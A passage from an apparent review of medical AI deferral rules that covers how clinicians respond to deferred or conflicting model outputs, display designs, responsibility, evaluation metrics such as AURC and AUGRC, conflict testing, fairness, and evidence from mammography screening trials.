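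If the only available action is a drug for which a false alarm carries a loss of 10, the figures are 18.4 and 9.4, and neither choice is a safe default. Deferring to a doctor, even with the harmful delay assumed above, would carry a loss of at most 6.7, so the hospital would do better to contact an on-call doctor elsewhere than to let the system choose.

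## What the doctor is shown and how well doctors decide deferred cases

A deferral rule needs an estimate of how often doctors are wrong about the cases it sends them, and that depends partly on what the system shows them. A system could hand the case of the woman with sudden breathlessness to a doctor in at least four ways:

| Handover | What her doctor sees | Main risk | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
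| No result | Nothing about embolism | The doctor takes the silence for a normal result | Volunteers judging photographs |
| Notice of deferral | A message that the system defers on embolism | The doctor doesn't know what the problem is | Clinicians, written cases |
| All outputs | The probabilities of embolism from the scan model (0.92), the laboratory model (0.06) and the record model (0.40), side by side | Anchoring, or staying too close to an answer already seen | Clinicians, but mostly with a single AI |
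| Disputed evidence | A clot on today's scan, a normal D-dimer from yesterday's blood, and the reason for deferral | Too much to read | Ratings by 12 people |

### Staying silent or announcing the deferral

Estimates from past cases, such as those for CoDoC, assume that doctors decide a deferred case as they would if the hospital had no AI.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar assumption with 198 online volunteers, who judged whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The team chose 80 photographs that an AI model had deferred, and the model's answer was right for half of them. Each volunteer saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

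Volunteers were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Calculated from the published averages, accuracy was about 56% with the prediction alone and 59% with both. Seeing the prediction without the notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already struggled with the photographs the model got wrong, so they were easier to mislead. Bondi and colleagues suspect the notice helped by making people concentrate harder.

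Clinicians reacted less well to a similar notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and the clinicians decided separately whether to treat each condition. They worked through three cases without AI and then six with it, three of which included a prediction the team had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system replaced the potentially harmful ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

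The results for the affected decisions were:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Deferral led to fewer errors than showing the wrong predictions but more than having no AI, so *OmniMed-Jev* isn't quite right to cite the study as evidence that deferral relocates errors instead of removing them.

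Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily than the one the model had deferred. This could explain why the volunteers did better with a notice, since they had only one question to answer about each photograph and no other prediction to distract them.

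Many hospital systems report on several conditions at once, so the clinicians' result is more relevant. If a system defers on the woman's embolism but still reports a high probability of pneumonia, her doctor may treat the pneumonia and stop looking. A notice that embolism still needs a decision might prevent this, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording.

Experience with decision-support tools may also help. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group had just 78 members, who tended to be older and were more often physicians, so the difference may have other causes.

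The team used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and about 89% of the hidden ones were wrong. Real deferral is much less precise, so a system that hides its outputs also withholds many correct ones from doctors. In the head CT study by Fang and colleagues, 65% of deferrals on disagreement would have withheld a correct answer.

### Showing the outputs

In a yes-or-no conflict, showing both outputs always puts the right answer in front of the doctor. The doctor still has to recognise it, and several experiments show that a wrong answer can easily mislead.

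*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, also led by Jabbour, of 457 clinicians in 13 US states. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

Flawed AI advice can mislead even doctors trained to evaluate it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered checking a model's output. The physicians could consult an AI while they worked through six written cases. Those whose AI gave accurate advice on every case averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose AI gave advice with planted errors on three cases averaged 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only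 on those three cases, the drop there was about 23 points. In one of the three, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. Because every physician took the course and could consult the AI, the trial doesn't show how much the course helped or whether flawed advice was worse than none.

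Experience doesn't fully protect specialists from wrong AI suggestions either. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites an experiment on mammograms in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category.

In all of these experiments, the doctor had one AI answer to accept or reject, so the results support caution about showing a single output more than they support hiding a contradiction. Two contradictory answers may be less misleading, because a doctor who sees 0.92 beside 0.06 knows that at least one model is badly wrong. But the doctor could also take whichever number fits a first impression as confirmation.

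Some evidence also supports showing the doctor the models' outputs. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in arrangements where either the AI or the clinician handed the case to the other. Deferring a case without showing the outputs is a handover of this kind. However, the finding concerns AI assistance in general, and a system defers when its outputs are less trustworthy than usual.

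The display can also help doctors judge how far to trust each output. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance to 272 participants, who may not have been clinicians. Participants made better decisions when shown how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when it was confident and wrong, but not when told its overall accuracy. Their decisions improved even though they did not report understanding the system better, so asking doctors whether a display is clear is a poor way to find out whether it works.

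In the woman's case, it would help the doctor to know how often the scan model had been right about patients with a positive scan and a normal D-dimer. But it is hard to find enough of these patients. One of the embolism studies described earlier had only two among 405 scans, so the screen should give the number of past cases as well as the percentage the model got right.

### Asking for the doctor's opinion first

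A system could ask for the doctor's own assessment before showing any model outputs. According to Bihorac, W. Michael Brode recommends this order in a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and asks developers to build it into their software.

There is only weak evidence that doctors are more accurate when they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

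The Stanford trial does show another reason to control whether the doctor or the AI answers first. When the AI had already seen the physician's list of three diagnoses, its answer included all of them in 48% of the exchanges that the researchers analysed. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3%. A language model's agreement is therefore weak confirmation if the doctor's opinion was in the record before the model answered. A deferral system avoids this problem because the models have already answered when the doctor gets the case, but the problem returns if the doctor types an opinion and asks the models to reconsider.

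An assessment recorded in advance is still useful for checking the system, because the hospital can compare doctors' judgments before and after they see the outputs and measure whether the display helps or misleads them.

### Revealing disagreement in stages

Showing a doctor every output becomes impractical with many models. MEDLEY, a proposal from researchers in Sweden, runs models from different developers in parallel and keeps their disagreements instead of merging their outputs into one answer. In Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Farhad Abtahi describes a display with two levels. The doctor first sees the consensus diagnosis and an indicator of uncertainty, and can expand the view to see minority diagnoses and information about each model's training background. The display stays simple for routine cases with high agreement.

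A demonstration used more than 30 language models and synthetic patients. Agreement between the models ranged from about 48% on complex cases to over 90% on well-established diagnoses. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed.

That case shows why a minority opinion can matter, but it also shows a weakness in using the level of agreement to decide what the doctor sees. If one model in 30 gives a different diagnosis, agreement is still 97%, and a display designed to stay simple when agreement is high could hide that diagnosis. It would be safer to also take into account how harmful missing the minority diagnosis would be. Abtahi says that the demonstration is not a clinical validation, and that researchers still need to compare doctors using MEDLEY with doctors using one model or none.

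A staged display also relies on busy doctors to open the second level. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, followed a tool called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department for four weeks. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the study covered 1,138 patients in two units, one with the tool and one without. Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% during the study, although reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate.

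Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. If that effect stayed constant, a doctor with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 14% chance eight hours later. Yesil blames fatigue, but workload or the kinds of patients who arrive may also differ later in a shift. The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations. SHAKED wasn't a deferral system, and doctors might pay more attention to a case specifically returned to them. Still, doctors should be able to see that two models conflict, and about what, without a click.

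### Conflict cards

*Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MDTRoom, an interface for doctors who work with panels of language-model agents on rare diseases. "MDT" stands for multidisciplinary team, a group of specialists who meet to discuss a patient. The researchers first had eight clinicians try an existing panel system. Seven said that disagreement between agents was useful to know about but hard to find, because the conflicting opinions appeared in neighbouring paragraphs of a long transcript.

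MDTRoom has three panels:

- **Patient data.** Each symptom, test result or scan finding carries labels showing which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis. If agents rely on the same item but reach different conclusions, the system marks it as a conflict.
- **Discussion.** A card for each agent shows its current diagnosis and whether it changed its opinion in that round.
- **Conflicts.** Each disagreement has its own card, which names the agents and the competing diagnoses. From the card, the doctor can find the disputed data, compare how the agents used the evidence or ask them to reconsider.

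A card for the woman could show the conflicting conclusions "embolism" and "no embolism", with links to the scan and the D-dimer result. Her doctor might then notice that the blood sample was a day old, which the doctor couldn't learn from the numbers 0.92 and 0.06. The doctor can also correct one agent without restarting the discussion. MDTRoom moves a card to a "resolved" group once the agents stop disagreeing, but panels can reach a false consensus, so a doctor should be able to reopen resolved conflicts.

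Twelve people with clinical backgrounds each worked on one case with the MDTRoom interface and one with a plain transcript of the agents' discussion. Their average age was 27, and they had between one and 15 years of experience. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how easily they could see why conflicts arose and which ones remained. The average rating was 5.58 with MDTRoom and 3.25 with the transcript. Mental demand averaged 3.83 with MDTRoom and 5.42 with the transcript. All 12 preferred MDTRoom.

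One participant said that the conflicts the interface flagged, over a bone marrow biopsy and an antibody test, were the main reasons the case was hard. But confidence in the diagnosis barely differed (5.67 against 5.42). The study measured opinions of the interface, not whether participants reached the right diagnosis more often. Good ratings for understanding can't replace a test of accuracy, since decisions in the 272-participant study improved without any reported gain in understanding.

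### What follows a disagreement in practice

Experiments with written cases don't show how disagreements develop in a hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the use of a commercial AI program for detecting embolisms at eight sites of one health system. The program marks a suspected clot on the scan and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. On 62,915 scans from the period when the program was in use, the radiologist and the program agreed 96.7% of the time. The program alone reported a clot on 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone did so on 1.6%.

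Radiologists rejected about 30% of the program's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have become less critical of it, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the positive results to accepting nearly all of them, so the decision on a returned case may depend on who is on duty.

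Radiologists didn't always look at the evidence they were given. The program offered a preview of the most suspicious image with each alert, but the median radiologist moved the cursor over it for only 32% of alerts. Agreement with the program was highest among radiologists who used the preview a moderate amount. Those who used it least and those who used it most both rejected about 19% of positive results, perhaps because the first group ignored the alerts and the second examined them critically.

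About 7.2% of patients had another scan within 30 days if the radiologist and the program had disagreed, compared with 3.7% if they had agreed. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, the radiologist and the program agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans that there was none.

This is at most weak evidence against the radiologists. The published percentages fit a group of about 48 patients, of whom 26 had a second scan that both sides read as clear. Treatment could have dissolved some of the clots between the scans. Even when both sides had reported a clot on the first scan, both reported one again on only 36% of follow-up scans.

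The opposite disagreement, in which only the program reported a clot, is more worrying. Judging by the percentages, about 26 of these patients had a second scan, and the radiologist and the program both found a clot on 8 of those scans. The radiologist may have missed the clot the first time, or it may have formed later. Doctors are also more likely to rescan patients who remain ill, so these few patients don't show how often the radiologist or the program was right in general.

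All of these disagreements were between a doctor and one program, so they don't show how doctors decide between two conflicting models. They do show that doctors can differ widely in how they respond to the same output, and that one doctor's response can change within a year. A deferral rule that assumes the same fixed error rate for every doctor will therefore be wrong for many doctors.

### Who should settle the disagreement

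How to resolve a conflict between a doctor and an AI system depends partly on its cause. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish mistakes by the doctor, malfunctions of the system and true disagreements, which an error by just one side doesn't explain. If one side has made an error, the other side's answer should stand. A true disagreement is harder to resolve because both sides may have reasonable grounds for their conclusions.

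One position is that the treating doctor should decide, as is usual. This leaves one identifiable person in charge, who can examine the patient. Kempt and colleagues worry that it also shifts the burden of proof to the doctor, who may feel obliged to justify departing from the AI's answer, although the AI can't explain that answer as a colleague could. Doctors may then become reluctant to propose rare diagnoses.

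Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for cases where an AI gives the second opinion on a diagnosis. If the AI confirms the first opinion, no further step is necessary. If it differs too much, the treating doctor should consult another doctor. Two doctors can resolve a disagreement by exchanging reasons, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI can't do. Current language models do give written reasons, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so this part of the argument still has some force.

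The number of second readings the rule requires varies widely. It would be about 33 per 1,000 scans at the disagreement rate in the embolism study. At the rate in the lung-nodule study described earlier, it would be 840 per 1,000 unless the hospital ignored minor differences. The rule doesn't catch errors when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer, which will happen more often if the doctor has seen the AI's answer first and anchored on it.

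Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma take a third position, that neither the doctor nor the AI should be presumed right. The evidence on accuracy partly supports this, since neither is reliably right when they disagree. But a hospital that adopts this position still needs someone with the authority to order another test or start treatment while the disagreement is unresolved.

These positions all concern a doctor disagreeing with an AI. When the models disagree with each other, the treating doctor hasn't yet taken a side and can arbitrate. The rule of disagreement can't be applied here unchanged. Whatever the doctor decides about the woman's embolism will contradict either the scan model or the laboratory model, so the rule, taken literally, would send every such case to a second doctor.

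A workable version would call in the second doctor only when the first is still unsure after checking the disputed evidence, or when a wrong decision could do serious harm. The second doctor should give an opinion before seeing the first one's, since doctors can anchor on each other as well as on a machine. Not presuming that either side is right carries over more easily. It means the system shouldn't present one model as the default and the other as an objection unless there is evidence that one is more reliable for patients like this one.

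### Responsibility after a case is returned

Kempt and Nagel note that legal responsibility and liability mostly stay with the doctor in charge, even when a second opinion influences the diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues add that a doctor may remain responsible for a decision but deserve less blame for it if the system made the error hard to avoid.

Negligence law generally asks whether a doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have in the same circumstances, which include what the system displayed. If the woman's doctor saw only a notice of deferral, it would be hard to fault the doctor for ignoring the scan model's 0.92, but a court might ask why the doctor ordered no further test after being warned that embolism was unresolved. If the doctor saw both outputs and went against the one that later proved right, the decision can look careless in hindsight.

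The conduct of the hospital and the developer also matters when a case is returned, because they decided when the system would defer, what it would show and whether anyone would be free to respond. If the notice led the doctor to overlook a condition, as may have happened in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the design of the notice contributed to the harm. Hospitals should therefore record what appeared on the screen, when the doctor saw it and the reasons for the doctor's decision. Without that record, nobody can later tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out to be wrong.

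## How deferral rules are tested for safety

Before any hospital uses a deferral rule, a developer can run it on the records of past patients with known diagnoses. This shows which results the system would have withheld and which errors it would have passed on. It doesn't show what doctors would have done with the deferred cases, so the rule also has to be tested with simulated or real doctors, and eventually in a working clinic.

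### The risk-coverage curve

A replay measures coverage, the share of cases on which the system gives a result, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. A stricter rule lowers coverage and usually selective risk as well.

Suppose a developer ranks ten past embolism patients by how closely the predictors agreed about them, with the closest agreement first. The system reports a result for only the first patient, then for the first two, and so on until it reports results for all ten. Its results for the third, eighth and ninth patients are wrong.

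| Patients answered | Latest result | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | right | 100% | 30% | 30% |

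The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among the cases the system decides, against coverage, the share of cases it decides. In this ten-patient example, selective risk stays at zero up to 20% coverage, jumps to 33%, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and rises again as the system decides the cases on which its predictors disagreed most. A hospital has to choose one point on the curve. At 70% coverage, three patients go to a doctor and one of the other seven gets a wrong result.

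Developers who compare deferral methods usually want one number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. For these patients, it is the average of the ten selective risks, 0.198.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. If the wrong result in third place had been in first place instead, AURC would have been 0.348 rather than 0.198. The whole increase comes from coverages of 10% and 20%, where the system reports results for only one or two patients and a single error makes up all or half of them. Few hospitals would run a system at these coverages, because it would defer at least eight patients in ten.

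Their alternative is generalised risk, which divides the number of errors among answered cases by the total number of cases, including deferred ones. It equals coverage multiplied by selective risk. The area under its curve against coverage (AUGRC) is 0.13 for the ten patients, and 0.15 if the third-place error moves to first place. Confident errors still count for more, which is appropriate because a deferral threshold rarely catches them. An error in first place has ten times the weight of one in last place, compared with 29 times under AURC.

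The choice of evaluation metric affects which method looks best. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence-scoring methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one set of everyday photographs, AURC ranked a method above another that was more accurate and better at ordering cases by confidence, because the more accurate method had made a few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. Medical records also contain wrong diagnoses, so a mistake in the test data can greatly worsen a system's AURC.

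For a large test set, AUGRC depends only on the accuracy a and on A, the chance that a randomly chosen right result ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

If the system defers at random, A is 0.5 and AUGRC is half the error rate. If it ranks every wrong result below every right one, AUGRC is half the square of the error rate. A published AUGRC is hard to interpret without these two reference points.

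Most studies count every error equally when calculating these areas, so a missed clot weighs the same as a false alarm. AUGRC also works with other penalties, so a developer could count a missed clot as 20 and a false alarm as 1, as in the examples of Chow's rule.

### Deferred cases are not correct answers

Counting deferred cases as correct can overstate accuracy, because the doctor who reviews them may get some wrong. A system that deferred every patient would score 100%. In the ten-patient example, counting the three deferred patients as correct gives an accuracy of 90% at 70% coverage. If the doctor gets two of the three right, the real accuracy is 80%. Generalised risk has a similar flaw at any single threshold, because it falls to zero when the system defers everyone. Averaging it over all coverages removes the advantage of deferring everyone.

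*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) reports deferred cases separately. The system it describes uses ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid gland to recommend a biopsy, suggest that none is necessary, or send the image to a radiologist. It contains five copies of one network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. If the five disagree by more than a set amount, the image goes to a radiologist. Otherwise, the system uses their average probability of cancer to decide, and sends images with a middling probability to a radiologist too.

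The main test used 5,000 images, of which 3,574 showed a malignant lump. For those 3,574, the system recommended a biopsy in 2,852 cases, sent 708 to a radiologist and suggested no biopsy in 14. Counting the 708 as detected gives a sensitivity of 99.6%, while counting only the biopsy recommendations gives 79.8%. The true sensitivity depends on how many of the 708 cancers radiologists would recognise, and the study didn't include any radiologists. If they recognised 90%, the whole process would miss 85 cancers, including 71 among the deferred images.

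A simpler measure, the uncertainty of the averaged probability, was a better signal for deferral than disagreement between the five networks. Its AUGRC was 0.023, compared with 0.030 for disagreement (lower is better). At the system's error rate of 11.2%, random deferral would score about 0.056 and a perfect ranking about 0.006. The five networks are near-copies, so this result may not apply to conflict between models that use different data, such as a scan model and a laboratory model.

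### When the data change

Sadib and colleagues then tested the system on 614 images from a different dataset without changing its thresholds. The table compares the two tests at the same setting.

| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant images | 71.5% | 38.4% |
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Error rate if the system classified every image | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| Error rate among images not sent | 162 of 3,443 (4.7%) | 83 of 227 (36.6%) |
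| Malignant images with a "no biopsy" suggestion | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 |

A safe system should defer more often on unfamiliar images, and this one deferred twice as often. Part of the rise, however, comes from the new data having a larger share of benign images. On the original data, the system sent 60% of benign images to a radiologist but only 20% of malignant ones, so the change in mix alone would raise the share deferred to about 44%. At these rates, a clinic where 5% of lumps are malignant should expect to defer about 58% of images, even if they look just like the original ones.

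Despite the extra deferral, the system's error rate on the images it kept was about the same as it would have been on all 614. All 83 errors were biopsy recommendations for benign lumps. The system missed no cancers, but it suggested "no biopsy" only six times, so the true share of cancers among such suggestions could be as high as 39%. With a stricter setting, the system sent 83.7% of the images to radiologists and still got 22 of the remaining 100 wrong.

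A rising deferral rate is therefore a useful warning that the data have changed, but it doesn't show that the remaining results are safe.

### Making the inputs disagree on purpose

Serious conflicts may be rare in an ordinary test set, so developers also create them. In a conflict test, they alter one input so that it contradicts the others and check whether the system defers. Harib and colleagues ran such a test by making two of their eight pneumonia models give inverted answers.

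Frimu-Pascu, Dobre and Olteanu (2026), in *An Agentic Multimodal Sensing Architecture for CT-Guided Wearable and Respiratory Monitoring*, ran a conflict test on OncoSense-Agent, a prototype that decides how urgently a clinician should review a patient with cancer in the chest. It adds up four risk scores:

priority = 0.40 × imaging + 0.25 × wearable device + 0.20 × breathing + 0.15 × treatment

A total below 0.30 means low priority, and a total above 0.50 means high priority. A separate check, the Safety Gate, marks a case as highly uncertain if the CT data are very unreliable, or if the priority is raised but the data behind it are not reliable enough.

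For the main test, the team used real measurements of CT quality from 139 patients and synthetic data for everything else. They also constructed 15 cases with contradictory sources, for example by combining an unreliable CT scan with worsening breathing or adding false readings from a faulty wearable device. The methods they compared assigned different priorities to 11 of the 15 cases. The paper doesn't report how often each method was right on these cases, so the disagreement doesn't show that OncoSense-Agent handled them better than a simple average would have.

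The Safety Gate responded to poor imaging, marking 15.8% of the patients with the best CT results and 60% of those with the worst. Frimu-Pascu and colleagues see the 60% as a sign that the gate is selective. But it also means that the gate let through four of the ten patients with the least usable CT results, and safety testing should determine why.

With the published weights, the gate could miss a conflict between sources. Suppose the breathing score is at its maximum of 1 and the other three scores are 0. The priority is then 0.20, which counts as low, and if all the data are reliable, neither condition for the Safety Gate applies. The paper mentions that conflict between sources can also lead to a "high uncertainty" label, but doesn't specify when. A conflict test should therefore include at least one case for each source in which that source contradicts all the others.

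Synthetic cases can show whether a gate works as its developers intended, but not how often real sources conflict, which source is usually right, or whether real faults resemble the invented ones. Developers can only construct the conflicts they have thought of. Real faults can also share a cause. For example, a very breathless patient may move during the scan and wear the device badly, which spoils two sources at once.

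A stronger test would use real patients with confirmed diagnoses and replace one of each patient's inputs with another patient's, so the tester knows which input is wrong. This test still can't reveal errors that all the models share, like those in the ClinEdge cases that every system failed, because the outputs don't conflict.

### Testing the rule together with a doctor

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) tested deferral with simulated clinicians in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. An auditor model predicts when another model is likely to be wrong or uncertain. The system hides that model's predictions in those cases, and the clinician decides without them.

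The team used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. In the triage task, the model predicted death or transfer to intensive care. In the discharge task, it predicted readmission within 30 days, using 58,817 records from Vanderbilt (58,827 according to the methods section) and 363,145 from Boston.

The clinicians' own assessments came from the records, but the team simulated their reactions to the model. The simulated clinicians changed their assessment only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always changed it for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or came in with a severe complaint, and they changed it 20% of the time for everyone else. The table gives AUROCs, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

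| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding some predictions worked better than showing them all only in the discharge task, where the clinicians were more accurate than the model. In Boston, the clinicians did slightly worse with even the best auditor than with no model. In triage, where the model was more accurate, the auditors hid too much useful information. The loss was larger with an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. At Vanderbilt, hiding some of this model's triage predictions lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to at best 0.842.

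The clinicians' discharge scores may be too high because the recorded readmission outcome may partly include the original admission. About half of the patients count as readmitted, a very large share for an emergency department, and the clinicians' decision to admit or discharge predicts this outcome remarkably well.

The simulation also assumes that hiding a prediction has no effect on the clinician. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more treatments after a deferral notice than when they had no AI. Brown and colleagues call for a trial with three groups, in which clinicians see every prediction, only those the auditor lets through, or none.

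### Fairness between groups

Brown and colleagues also measured whether errors fell equally on different groups of patients. They averaged two differences between groups, one in the share of true cases detected and the other in the false alarm rate. If a system detects 80% of emergencies in one group and 70% in another, with false alarm rates of 10% and 14%, the result is (10 + 4)/2 = 7 percentage points. They calculated this for race, age and gender and added the three values.

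At least one auditor improved on the clinicians' accuracy without making the outcome less fair when the model was more accurate than the clinicians. When the clinicians were more accurate, they were either fairer than at least one auditor or not significantly different in fairness. With the realistic model, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. The auditor that checked for uncertainty was the fairest of the three in four of eight comparisons, but only two of those differences were statistically significant.

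This measure covers wrong decisions but not who has to wait for a decision. A system could make equally few errors in two groups and still defer cases from one group three times as often. Brown and colleagues themselves warn that an auditor might learn to hide predictions for a whole group, leaving it without the benefits of the model.

The study didn't separately analyse patients with sparse data, an obvious group to check. These patients may be new to the hospital, unable to afford tests, or registered under several names. Suppose they make up 200 of 1,000 patients, and a rule based on uncertainty defers 60% of them but only 20% of everyone else. They would make up 120 of the 280 deferred cases, or 43% of the queue. They would get more attention than other patients if doctors answer promptly, but wait longest if the queue is slow.

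If a deferral rule relies on conflict between results, a patient with only one usable result can't trigger it, so the system may pass that result on unchecked. Developers should therefore report coverage, selective risk and waiting time separately by the number of results each patient has. Requiring a minimum number of results before the system may answer would prevent this problem, but it would also send more patients with few results to the doctor's queue.

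### Evidence from breast screening

The largest tests of selective AI in real clinics come from breast screening, where most mammograms are normal and many countries have two radiologists read each one.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. It marked another 1.5% as highly suspicious and warned any radiologist who was about to pass one of those as normal. It did not classify the remaining examinations, about 42% of the total.

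Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI system. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women were recalled for further tests with AI. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But the study wasn't randomised, and some radiologists tended to use the AI software for examinations tagged as normal and read the others without it. The adjustment was designed to correct for this habit, but the groups may still have differed in other ways.

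PRAIM didn't test what happens when AI decides alone, because radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues later calculated that if nobody had read the examinations AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower.

That calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found among normal-tagged examinations. They found 20 in 154,891 of these examinations (about 13 per 100,000) when they used the AI software, and 25 in 107,164 (about 23 per 100,000) when they did not. The difference may be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of software. They may also have looked less carefully at examinations with a "normal" tag, which they read faster. Only follow-up over two or three years will show how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed.

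The hybrid reading study published in *Radiology* in 2025 tested a rule closer to true deferral. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI cleared or recalled a woman only when it was confident, and two radiologists read every other examination. The study used past cases, 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations, with detection and recall rates similar to those of ordinary double reading. The rule would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had detected at screening. The lead researcher, Verboom, says in RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* that further research is necessary, ideally a prospective trial.

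*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) presents the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026) describes the trial's rule, under which the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, one radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

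In a trial of AI-supported mammography, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*). These rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, so the difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported method was not worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This is strong evidence for using AI to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, but not for leaving mammograms unread, because at least one radiologist read each of them.

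In a prospective study in *Nature Medicine*, AI excluded low-risk mammograms, and radiologists read only about a third of examinations, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly the same amount. The higher detection rate doesn't show whether the excluded examinations were safe to leave unread, because a cancer missed in one of them usually appears only later, as an interval cancer.

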